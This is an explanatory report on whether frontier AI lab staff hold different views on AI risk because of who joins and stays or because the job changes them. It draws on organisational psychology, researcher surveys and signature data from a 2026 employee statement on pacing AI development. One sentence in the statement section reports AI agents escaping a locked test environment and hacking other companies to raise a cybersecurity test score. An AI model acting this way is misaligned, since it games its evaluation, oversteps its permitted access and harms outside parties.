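# Who joins and who leaves frontier AI labs: selection by prior views on AI risk

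## How a workforce can differ from outsiders without anyone changing their mind

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Employees of these labs, like others who follow the subject, hold risk beliefs, which are views on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how soon. People often reduce their risk beliefs to one number, informally called p(doom), which is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some put it above one half. Accelerationists think developers should move faster and that fears of catastrophe are exaggerated or matter less than the benefits.

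The insider-outsider gap is the difference in beliefs about AI risk between the staff of a frontier lab and a stated group outside it. Staff may be more or less worried than the outside group. If they already held their views when they applied, the gap reflects who took the job, not what they learned there. In that case, the gap is not evidence that staff have seen something alarming or that the public has misunderstood the technology, though the staff's views may still be correct.

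### Where a gap can come from

Suppose half the staff at a lab worry about an AI catastrophe, compared with one in five people in the profession. Worried people may have applied in larger numbers, and the lab may have made them offers more often, intentionally or not. They may also have stayed longer than their colleagues. Selection refers to differences in belief that come from who applies, whom the lab hires and who stays, rather than from anyone revising an opinion. One form of selection is differential attrition, in which people with one view leave at a higher rate than people with another.

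Influence is a change in a person's beliefs caused by working at the lab, whether through colleagues, pay, the role or inside information. It can raise or lower p(doom). *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a review by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, lists among the drawbacks of lab jobs that financial and social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about risks. That would tend to lower p(doom). An engineer who sees an unreleased model do something alarming might instead raise their estimate, based on evidence that outsiders will not get for months.

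Evidence that everyone sees, such as a startling public release, moves opinion inside and outside the labs together, so by itself it opens no gap between them. Anyone who surveys only the staff could mistake the change for the employer's influence. If employees' average p(doom) doubles over three years, their employer may have had nothing to do with it, because the average among comparable people elsewhere may have doubled too.

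These sources overlap in practice. Suppose the job makes an employee more worried about AI risk and she resigns. Influence changed her mind and her exit adds to differential attrition, but a survey of the remaining staff will not include her.

### Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model

The idea that sorting can give a workplace its character is much older than the AI industry. Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist, set it out in his 1987 article *The People Make the Place*. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, restated it for managers, saying that an organisation's character depends on who it attracts, who it selects and who stays. He argues that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different kinds of people go into the two trades, and that the merger of Chrysler and Mercedes failed because the two carmakers had different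 kinds of people. An organisation's character in turn helps determine who will want to work there next.

Schneider uses "selection" to mean only the hiring step. In arguments about AI labs, the word usually covers all three steps, and it has that wider meaning from here on.

Schneider meant his account of sorting partly as a warning. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, summarise his theory that a staff that comes to share backgrounds and orientations loses some of its ability to respond to outside threats and changes, and the organisation stagnates and eventually declines. They add that ordinary recruiting habits, such as returning every year to the same universities with the same tests and cut-off scores, also narrow a firm's intake, whether or not anyone there wants a uniform staff.

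Researchers who tested the model mostly measured personality, and their results are mixed. Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, compared roughly 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers' personalities differed between organisations and between industries. But the study measured managers at only one point in time, after both sorting and influence could have acted, so it can't separate the two. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, also pointed out that differences between organisations do not show that the people within any one of them grow more alike. Using several waves of data, they found that hiring did most to make people within an organisation similar, while attraction did most to make organisations differ. If beliefs about AI behaved like personality,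 which nobody has established, the contrast between two labs would depend more on who applies than on who passes the interviews.

Tests of a single step, such as joining or leaving, have sometimes found little evidence of an effect. Bretz and colleagues gave students, most of them in their final year, a questionnaire on fourteen psychological needs, such as achievement and affiliation. The students then watched taped interviews with two fictional organisations, one that rewarded individual performance and one that rewarded collective effort, and accepted an offer from one of them. Students who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other thirteen needs. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* tested the leaving step and found no support for the claim that the people who stay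 are more alike.

Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025) separate the steps most completely in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*. They followed a representative German panel from 2005 to 2017 and split it into people who joined an occupation, stayed in one or left. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, and those who resembled their fellow workers less were more likely to leave. People who stayed in similar occupations also grew more alike, an influence that the field calls "socialisation". All three mechanisms appeared, but their effects were small. In the 2005–2009 data, the average personality distance (how far apart two people's scores lie) was 22.85 between two people who both stayed in an occupation and 22.90 between one who stayed and one who left.

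How far these findings apply to AI labs is uncertain. Few people choose an employer by how extraverted its staff are, but they may well consider whether its product could kill everyone, so sorting by views on AI risk could be far stronger than any sorting in the German data. Opinions also change more easily than personality, so a lab's influence on its staff's views could be stronger too. The personality studies show that these mechanisms exist and can operate together, but not how large their effects are at AI labs.

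### The arithmetic

Call a person "worried" if their p(doom) is above some threshold, say 10%. It helps to count in odds, meaning the number of worried people divided by the number who are not worried. If 20% of a group is worried, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds are convenient because each stage of sorting simply multiplies them:

odds among staff = odds in the applicant pool × ratio of application rates × ratio of hiring rates × ratio of average tenures

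Each ratio is the figure for worried people divided by the figure for everyone else. The number of worried people who join in a year is the number in the pool, times the share of them who apply, times the share of those applicants whom the lab hires. Multiplying that by the average number of years they stay gives the number of worried people on staff at any moment. Dividing this by the same product for everyone else gives the formula.

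Suppose worried people make up 20% of a pool of 10,000. They are twice as likely as the others to apply, 1.5 times as likely to be hired if they apply, and stay 1.5 times as long. With steady hiring, they would eventually make up about 53% of the workforce without anyone changing their mind.

| Stage | Worried | Not worried | Odds | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.25 | 20% |
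| Apply each year (10% against 5%) | 200 | 400 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Join each year (15% against 10% of applicants) | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 43% |
| On staff (3 years against 2 years) | 90 | 80 | 1.125 | 53% |

Together, these ratios turn a profession in which one-fifth of people are worried about AI risk into a workforce in which more than half are, though none of the ratios is extreme and a recruiter might not notice any of them.

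If there were no sorting, the lab's 170 staff would start out as a representative sample of the pool, with 34 worried and 136 not. To reach the same 90 worried staff, influence would have to convert 56 of the 136, or 41%. Moderate sorting and heavy persuasion can therefore produce the same head count. Converting that many people would be a lot for one employer, though not impossible, and the comparison doesn't prove that selection is the more likely explanation in any real lab.

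Many other combinations also produce 53%. An application ratio of 4.5 does so with no difference in hiring or tenure, as does an application ratio of 2 combined with influence that converts 29% of the unworried. A survey of current staff measures only the final share, so it can't separate these factors. Even a gap of zero doesn't show that selection and influence were absent. The table has 90 worried and 80 unworried staff. If the job reassured 56 of the worried ones, the lab would be back at 20%, the same share as in its applicant pool, because strong selection and strong influence had canceled out.

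The ratios can also fall below one. In the comments under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on how companies can act against the wishes of their own staff, a commenter who works at OpenAI guesses that many people who take extinction risk seriously refuse to join the company, and that people who care a lot often leave, largely because of stress. In an invented example where worried people apply half as often as others, are hired at the same rate and stay two-thirds as long, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.083, and 8% of the staff are worried. Worried people could therefore make up 53% of the staff at one lab and 8% at another that draws on the same profession, without anyone at either lab changing their mind.

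The hiring ratio can move away from one even when no interviewer ever asks about catastrophe. In the essay's toy case, a company is considering a step that carries a true 10% chance of destroying the world, and people's estimates of that chance vary at random. If the company ends up with employees whose estimates are low enough to make the step look acceptable, its whole staff will sincerely, and mistakenly, support it. The essayist uses the case to show that this can happen without anyone planning it, not as an accurate picture of real companies. In the discussion below the essay, the essayist adds that the filter could be hidden in judgements about "culture fit" or come from a trait that merely correlates with low estimates. The essayist also points out that whenever a study finds no such filter, somebody can reply that the real one is more indirect. A claim about hiring therefore needs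 a stated mechanism before anyone can check it.

The formula assumes a lab of roughly constant size. In a fast-growing lab, the tenure ratio matters less because most people have not been there long enough to leave. The results also depend on the threshold for counting someone as worried, and sorting among people above 10% can look quite different from sorting among people above 50%. In a survey, the ratio of response rates enters the formula as another factor. If worried staff are twice as likely to respond, the lab with a true share of 53% will appear to have 69%.

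### Joining to reduce the danger takes two beliefs

Most reasons for taking a job at a frontier lab, such as the pay or the technical interest, appeal to worried and unworried people alike. Worried people could still apply at a higher rate than others, because some applicants take the job chiefly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. These safety-motivated applicants need to believe both that the danger is large and that their presence at the lab lowers the risk by more than their labour and reputation add to it.

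The disagreement over the second belief is mostly among people who worry about AI risk. 80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously and still calls its own recommendation on working at frontier AI companies complicated. It thinks such a role is the highest-impact option for some of its readers, but that some of these roles might be extremely harmful, and that anyone who takes one should be willing to leave if they conclude the work is harmful. The post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against joining. In the discussion around it, one participant complains that 80,000 Hours' job listings send readers to the labs' vacancies unprepared. Another asks whether critics would prefer the labs to fill those jobs with less capable or less worried people.

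This second belief can produce the application ratio in the earlier example. Suppose 5% of unworried people apply, along with 20% of worried people who think the lab helps and none of the worried people who think it does harm. If half of the worried think the lab helps, 10% of worried people apply, which gives the ratio of 2 in the table. If only a quarter think so, worried and unworried people apply at the same rate. Below a quarter, worried people make up a smaller share of applicants than of the pool, even though the people most likely to apply are worried.

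How likely someone thinks disaster is and whether they think working at a lab would help are logically separate beliefs, but they are unlikely to be independent. Someone who puts p(doom) at 90% usually thinks that the labs' current methods will fail or that the race between labs is itself the danger. Either opinion makes a lab an odd place to try to help, so the most pessimistic people will tend to stay out. Some may still join, because a person can think disaster nearly certain and believe that a lab is the only place where one employee could reduce the risk by even a hundredth of a percentage point.

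Suppose that of the 2,000 worried people in the pool, 1,500 are moderately worried, with a p(doom) between 10% and 50%, and 500 are very worried, with a p(doom) above 50%. Suppose also that 60% of the moderately worried and 20% of the very worried think the lab helps. At the rates above, 180 moderately worried people and 20 very worried people apply, alongside 400 unworried people. The moderately worried rise from 15% of the pool to 30% of applicants, while the very worried fall from 5% to about 3%. Such a lab would have a larger share of worried people than the profession, but a smaller share of very worried people.

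The second belief can also affect who leaves. An employee can hold the same p(doom) for years, lose faith that the company is a good place to work on the problem, and resign. A survey that measures only p(doom) will record no change in her before she goes. The job's incentives would most plainly protect this second belief, since giving it up means giving up the job, at least for someone who joined because of it. One commenter on the *Irresponsible Companies* essay describes employees who reason that their company's survival is good for safety, because a weaker company would cede power to less responsible ones. The commenter does not call this reasoning wrong, but worries that so many people at so many different AI companies believe it of their own employer.

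### The sign of the gap depends on the outsiders

In the invented lab, 53% of staff are worried. They look alarmed compared with a profession where 20% are worried, but complacent compared with a safety non-profit where 95% are. A statement that lab staff are "more worried" is incomplete without a comparison group.

Outside groups are also self-selected, which makes it harder to choose one for comparison. People rarely come to run an AI-safety organisation without first concluding that the risk is high, so a survey of these leaders mostly samples people who already held that view. Professional forecasters may be selected in the opposite direction, because a forecaster who decided that AI was likely to end civilisation might well have left to work on the problem, leaving a calmer group behind. AI researchers in general are the most common comparison group, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers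 concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not" in its title. A lab's staff may therefore seem alarmed compared with AI researchers but only mildly concerned compared with the leaders of safety non-profits.

Lab staff may also differ from the public because of their occupations. Most are engineers and researchers, and if engineers see AI differently from teachers or nurses, a comparison with the general public will wrongly attribute that difference to the employer. To avoid this problem, Bretz and colleagues edited their taped interviews so that no particular job came up and the students chose between organisations, not occupations. The 1998 comparison of managers found separate effects for industry and organisation, so part of what distinguishes one lab's staff from the public may be common to every AI company rather than particular to that lab.

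Which outsiders to compare a lab's staff with depends on the question. The general public is the right group for judging whether a lab's decisions reflect the risk beliefs of the people who will live with the results, and that comparison should include any differences caused by sorting. To isolate the effect of who applies, one would compare applicants with others in the same profession who did not apply. For the effect of hiring, one would compare new hires with the applicants the lab rejected. To measure how working at a lab changes people's views, one would compare the same people before and after they joined, and also track similar people who went elsewhere over the same years. The closest match would be candidates who declined an offer from the lab. Labs know who those people are and outside researchers generally do not, so published comparisons tend to use looser groups, such as people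 who publish conference papers.

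## How far lab staff and outside researchers differ on AI risk

A direct measure of the gap would require asking the same questions of a frontier lab's staff and of similar people elsewhere. Surveys that compare AI researchers in companies with those in universities come close, but they count any firm that employs AI researchers as "industry", so an engineer at Anthropic falls into the same group as one at a bank or a carmaker. The fullest evidence on how the labs differ from one another is a statement that more than a thousand of their employees signed in July 2026.

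### Industry and academia

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they think is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. The Responsible AI UK article mentioned earlier is based on the same survey. The team, at University College London, collected 43,325 AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024, and in June 2024 emailed a random 99,516 of their authors. Of these, 7.6% started the survey and about 5% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in companies or government.

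The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", rather than asking for a p(doom), and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, which the team defined as the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or lost jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% worried most about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act as people intend.

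These figures seem hard to reconcile with an earlier, widely reported survey. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to the summary in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, which would make them "worried" under the threshold in the earlier worked example.

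The two findings are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% can still worry most about fake news or layoffs, which are already happening, and would count as worried in one survey but not in the other. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own question allowed each person only one main worry, so it missed anyone whose second-biggest worry was catastrophe. A lab's staff could look much more alarmed than "AI researchers" or about the same, depending on which question they answered.

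Responsible AI UK reports that the share who named existential risk was about the same in industry as in academia, but the industry group is small. If the 23% of respondents outside universities answered the open question as often as everyone else, they gave about 850 answers, and 3.4% of those is 29 people. With so few, the team could easily have missed a difference of one percentage point, but would almost certainly have noticed if people in industry had named existential risk twice as often as academics.

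Researchers in firms were more likely than academics to think the public too anxious about AI. More of them named hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry, and almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms and compared their choices with those of the British public. Both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers in firms who thought the public too anxious may have had those harms in mind rather than extinction.

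Respondents' views differed more according to what they expect from the technology. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not were far more likely to name hype as their main worry (10% against 2%). Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

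That matters for frontier labs, because a company that sets out to build AGI will struggle to attract people who think the goal is unrealistic. Its staff would then tend to be more afraid of catastrophe than other researchers, and keener on speed, even if nobody considered applicants' views on risk. The essay on irresponsible companies described this kind of hidden, correlated filter. The survey can't confirm that such a filter operates at any lab, because O'Donovan and colleagues did not report results for frontier-lab staff separately.

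The widest gap in the survey was between researchers and the public. Nine percent of researchers thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of people in a 2023 survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of researchers did not believe AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of people in the British survey. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading these comparisons too precisely, because their respondents came from 92 countries and the public sample came only from Britain. Still, if a lab hired AI researchers at random, its staff would look much less worried than the public from the start, and so would most university computer science departments.

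AI scientists are less worried than the public on balance, but many still see high risks. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Many lab employees who speak about both danger and promise may hold the most common view in their profession.

### Safety researchers and other experts

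Field asked more directly about catastrophe and grouped respondents by the kind of work they do. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings for six of them.

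| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
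| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Judging by the shares and averages that Field reports, the subgroups contain only about 14 people in industry and seven or eight safety researchers. The industry and academic averages never differ by much more than 0.3 points, and an average of 14 people's ratings can easily shift that much by chance. The differences also don't all point the same way. People in industry were slightly more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

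Safety researchers' views were far from everyone else's. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, their average was 1.7 points below the academics' on a scale that spans only four points, a gap too large to attribute to chance even with seven people. But most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also supported Field's study, so they may not represent safety researchers in general. Like the leaders of safety organisations, they were also self-selected. Their answers show that people sort strongly into roles by their beliefs, and that it would be misleading to treat a lab's safety team as typical of its staff.

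Field also suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the subject. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goal. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. If learning the arguments makes people worry, working at a lab where colleagues discuss them daily could raise an employee's p(doom).

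The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the problem. In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. When respondents rated the same statements again, their concern had risen slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence for selection, because a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor test of what years among worried colleagues might do.

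### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, employees of several labs published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and the rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than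 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on launch day, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at other companies such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Mistral. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

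Larger companies tend to have more signers, so Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the number of signers at three of the companies by the number of people who list each company as their employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces his figures. They date from the evening of the launch, so they include a few more signers than akrolsmir's copy.

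| Employer | Share who signed | Signers | LinkedIn headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Anthropic staff signed at about three times OpenAI's rate and five times Google's. thezvi remarks that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the one lab conspicuously missing. akrolsmir's copy appears to contain no signers from xAI or SpaceX.

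The headcounts are rough, because some people keep an old employer on their LinkedIn profile and others have no profile. Google's figures are the least reliable, because Trask's headcount seems to cover DeepMind while the signers include Google staff elsewhere, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's own rate may be below 1.9%. But only very large errors would remove the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic's headcount is correct, the two rates would match only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees instead of 10,473. If LinkedIn missed a third of Anthropic's staff and overstated OpenAI's by half, Anthropic's rate would still be 6.5% and OpenAI's 5%.

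### How much of the difference is belief

A signature rate combines two things:

share who signed = share who agree with the statement × share of those people who go on to sign

If staff who agreed with the statement were equally ready to sign it at every lab, the share who agreed would have to be 2.9 times as large at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Anthropic's share can't exceed 100%, so OpenAI's could be at most about 34% and, by the same reasoning, Google's at most about 20%. If more than about 34% of OpenAI's staff agreed, some of the difference in signatures must come from how ready people were to sign.

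It seems likely that more than a third did agree, because the request was so mild. A person can want governments to prepare a way of slowing down without thinking that catastrophe is likely. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause". thezvi thinks the careful wording was deliberate and that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, objected to the same caution and called the statement "softpedaling". The statement is a weak test of p(doom) because people with quite different estimates could sign it.

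The comments that 70 signers left on launch day show a wide range of views, which the total number of signers does not reflect. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the pace of development was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. David Clyde, who works at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned attempt to an improvised one.

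Willingness to sign probably varied a lot between employers. Anthropic publicly supported the petition, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed by name. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, and its chief scientist and chief research officer signed. Google responded more neutrally, telling Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely". Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Signature rates were generally higher at companies that responded more warmly, as one would expect if endorsement made signing easier. But a company whose staff already agreed with the petition would also be more likely to endorse it.

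Timing suggests that the public endorsements explain only some of the signatures. Employees were circulating the petition before its launch, according to Metz and Ghaffary, and Anthropic posted its support on launch day. About 86% of the signatures the petition had by early August were there by that evening. Staff may still have known informally what their leaders thought. They could also see who else had signed, and an undecided engineer had less to fear from signing if their manager and teammates already had. Either would be influence in the sense defined earlier if it changed anyone's view of the danger. If it only made people more willing to sign for a view they already held, it raised the signature rate without changing the lab's risk beliefs.

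Signers could also withhold their names, and 267 of them (24% of the launch-day list) did. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that the signers had passed an identity check. An anonymous signature earns no credit with colleagues and carries little risk of annoying an employer, so it is probably a better sign of sincere agreement than a named one. Some anonymous signers worked at Anthropic, even though their chief executive had signed openly. They evidently saw some risk in being named, perhaps from outside the company.

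Meta's staff, by contrast, had little encouragement from the top. According to Huxiu, Mark Zuckerberg publicly argued on the day of the launch that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation is the more dangerous course. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. Signing probably took more conviction at Meta than at Anthropic, so Meta's 62 signers may be more worried on average than Anthropic's 533, even if Meta's staff as a whole are less worried.

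A general reluctance to sign petitions is unlikely to explain why so few Meta employees signed the statement on pacing. In April 2026 Meta began recording some employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots as AI training data, and about 1,600 employees eventually signed a petition against it (Fortune, 2026), roughly 26 times as many as signed the statement. The comparison is imperfect, because monitoring affects employees personally and much of Meta's workforce doesn't work on frontier models.

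The absence of xAI signers is harder to interpret. If xAI staff had signed at Google's rate, there would have been about 19 signers per 1,000 employees, so it is difficult to attribute zero to chance. But signatures cluster because people pass petitions to friends and teammates, and a company will have no signers if nobody there passes the petition on. Huxiu describes xAI's owner, Elon Musk, as the leader of the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, and Gold lists him among those who endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an international body to set standards for new models. Staff who agreed with Musk might have been expected to sign. The xAI staff may not have signed because they had little concern about AI risk, feared their employer or never saw the petition.

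### Other letters and petitions

Huxiu notes that the 2023 pause letter came from outsiders and that no core figures from the leading companies signed it. Lab staff did sign the 2026 statement, but this does not necessarily mean they had become much more worried. The pause letter's signers wanted development to stop, whereas the 2026 signers wanted the means to slow it later and had the backing of two of the companies concerned. An employee whose views had not changed could have refused to sign the first and signed the second.

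A one-sentence statement from May 2023 is stronger evidence of what its signatories believed than the 2026 text is. Field recounts that many prominent AI scientists signed it, and it ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Anyone who signed accepted that extinction was a serious possibility. The 2026 text does not mention extinction, and thezvi sees this as one of the choices that let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger.

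Statements by current staff also miss anyone who has already resigned. Former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the company's planned restructuring, which they saw as a threat to its non-profit mission. A spokesperson replied that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. According to Fortune, the organisers answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter did. If worried people do leave a lab faster than others, counting current staff's signatures will disproportionately miss them, while a letter from former staff can include them.

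### Sectors, labs or job roles

Among people who build or study AI, the clearest measured divide over catastrophic risk is by job role, between safety researchers and almost everyone else. Industry and academia as a whole hardly differ. The labs probably differ, with Anthropic's staff the most worried of the three Trask compared, but by less than the signature rates suggest. This evidence doesn't establish whether lab staff are more worried than similar people outside the labs. Only employees of AI companies could sign the statement, so no outside group faced the same request.

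Part of the difference between labs could come from their mix of job roles. Suppose that 30% of safety researchers and 2% of other staff signed at every lab. The overall signature rate would be 9.8% at a lab where safety researchers made up 28% of the staff, and 3.4% at one where they made up 5%. These are almost exactly the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI, even though people in the same role would have signed at the same rate at both labs.

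The job titles on akrolsmir's list give mixed support for this explanation. Most signers at Anthropic and OpenAI who gave a title used a generic one, usually "Member of Technical Staff", so nobody can calculate signing rates by role from the list. At Meta, where people described their jobs more fully, at least a dozen of the roughly 50 named signers worked in safety, security, alignment or preparedness, which is surely far more than those teams' share of the company. But Anthropic's signers also include recruiters, account executives and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude. For role mix to explain the whole gap, more than a quarter of Anthropic's staff would have to be safety researchers, and sales staff would have to be no more likely to sign there than at OpenAI.

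Lab staff may differ from outsiders more over how soon powerful AI will arrive than over how dangerous it will be. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Field's academic and industry respondents also tended to doubt that existing methods could produce AGI. The signers of the 2026 statement, by contrast, described automated AI research as close at hand. Zhao said the labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts consider an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, plausible within two years.

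The surveys are older than the statement, and some of their respondents would probably answer differently now. The rest of the gap could come from selection, since someone who doubts that current methods can reach AGI has little reason to join a company betting on them. It could also come from what people see once they work at a lab. Matthew Rahtz, who works at Google and has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote in his comment that the recent pace of progress had still shocked him.

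## What studies of other workplaces found about mission, sorting and change

Researchers studying other workplaces have found ways to separate sorting from influence. Some randomly varied a job advertisement and compared the applicants each version attracted. Others measured people before and after they entered an institution. None of this research was about AI, but it gives some idea of how much a recruiting pitch can change a workforce and how much the job itself changes it later.

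### Two posters for the same job

In 2010 Zambia's government began hiring health workers, two for each of 167 rural communities. It wanted skilled people, but officials feared that advertising a career would attract applicants who cared less about their neighbours. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested that fear by randomly assigning one of two recruiting posters to each of 48 districts. The career poster promoted the chance to "gain skills and boost your career" and listed better-paid jobs it could lead to, such as nurse or clinical officer. The community poster read, "Want to serve your community?" Both advertised the same job with the same entry requirements.

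About 8.7 people applied per health post where the career poster hung and 10.0 where the community poster hung, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the two posters attracted somewhat different people. The table compares the 1,585 candidates who came to an interview with those the local panels then chose. "Prosociality" is concern for the community, which the team measured by asking candidates whether they expected to stay there and how closely they identified its interests with their own.

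| Average | Applicants, career poster | Applicants, community poster | Chosen, career poster | Chosen, community poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Aim for a higher-ranked health job | 25% | 19% | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality score | 2.34 | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

Applicants who responded to the career poster had better exam results and more ambition. They also scored lower on prosociality, as the officials had feared, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance, and there was no gap among the people the panels chose.

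Ashraf and colleagues' explanation is that talented people had better-paid alternatives to a village health job, so those who applied anyway probably cared a good deal about the village. The panels mostly chose on talent. A candidate with no outstanding quality had about a 9% chance of selection. Ranking in the top three on exam results added 15 to 19 percentage points, while ranking in the top three on prosociality added 3 to 7. By choosing the most talented candidates, the panels also got the most devoted. In the earlier formula, the career poster lowered the application ratio for prosocial people, and a higher hiring ratio offset this.

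The team followed 307 new health workers for 18 months. Those attracted by the career poster made on average 94 more household visits than the others, a difference of 29%. They also organised about twice as many community meetings and were no more likely to quit. Exam scores and the other traits the team measured explained 44% of the difference in visits. The rest came from unmeasured qualities, so a recruiting message can sort people on qualities their employer doesn't observe.

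The experiment also measured what the new workers believed about the job. When they arrived at the training school, each divided 50 beans among cards describing the job's possible benefits. The career-poster group put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the community-poster group did. Everyone then trained together for a year and received the same information about promotion. When the workers repeated the exercise 22 months later, the two groups gave similar answers. The community-poster group had raised the weight it put on careers by 27% and lowered the weight on community service by 15%. The career-poster group, which already knew about the promotion prospects, had not changed its answers.

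The gap in household visits, however, was about the same size in each of the three half-years, even though shared information had removed the difference in what the two groups believed about the job.

### Advertising a company's good works

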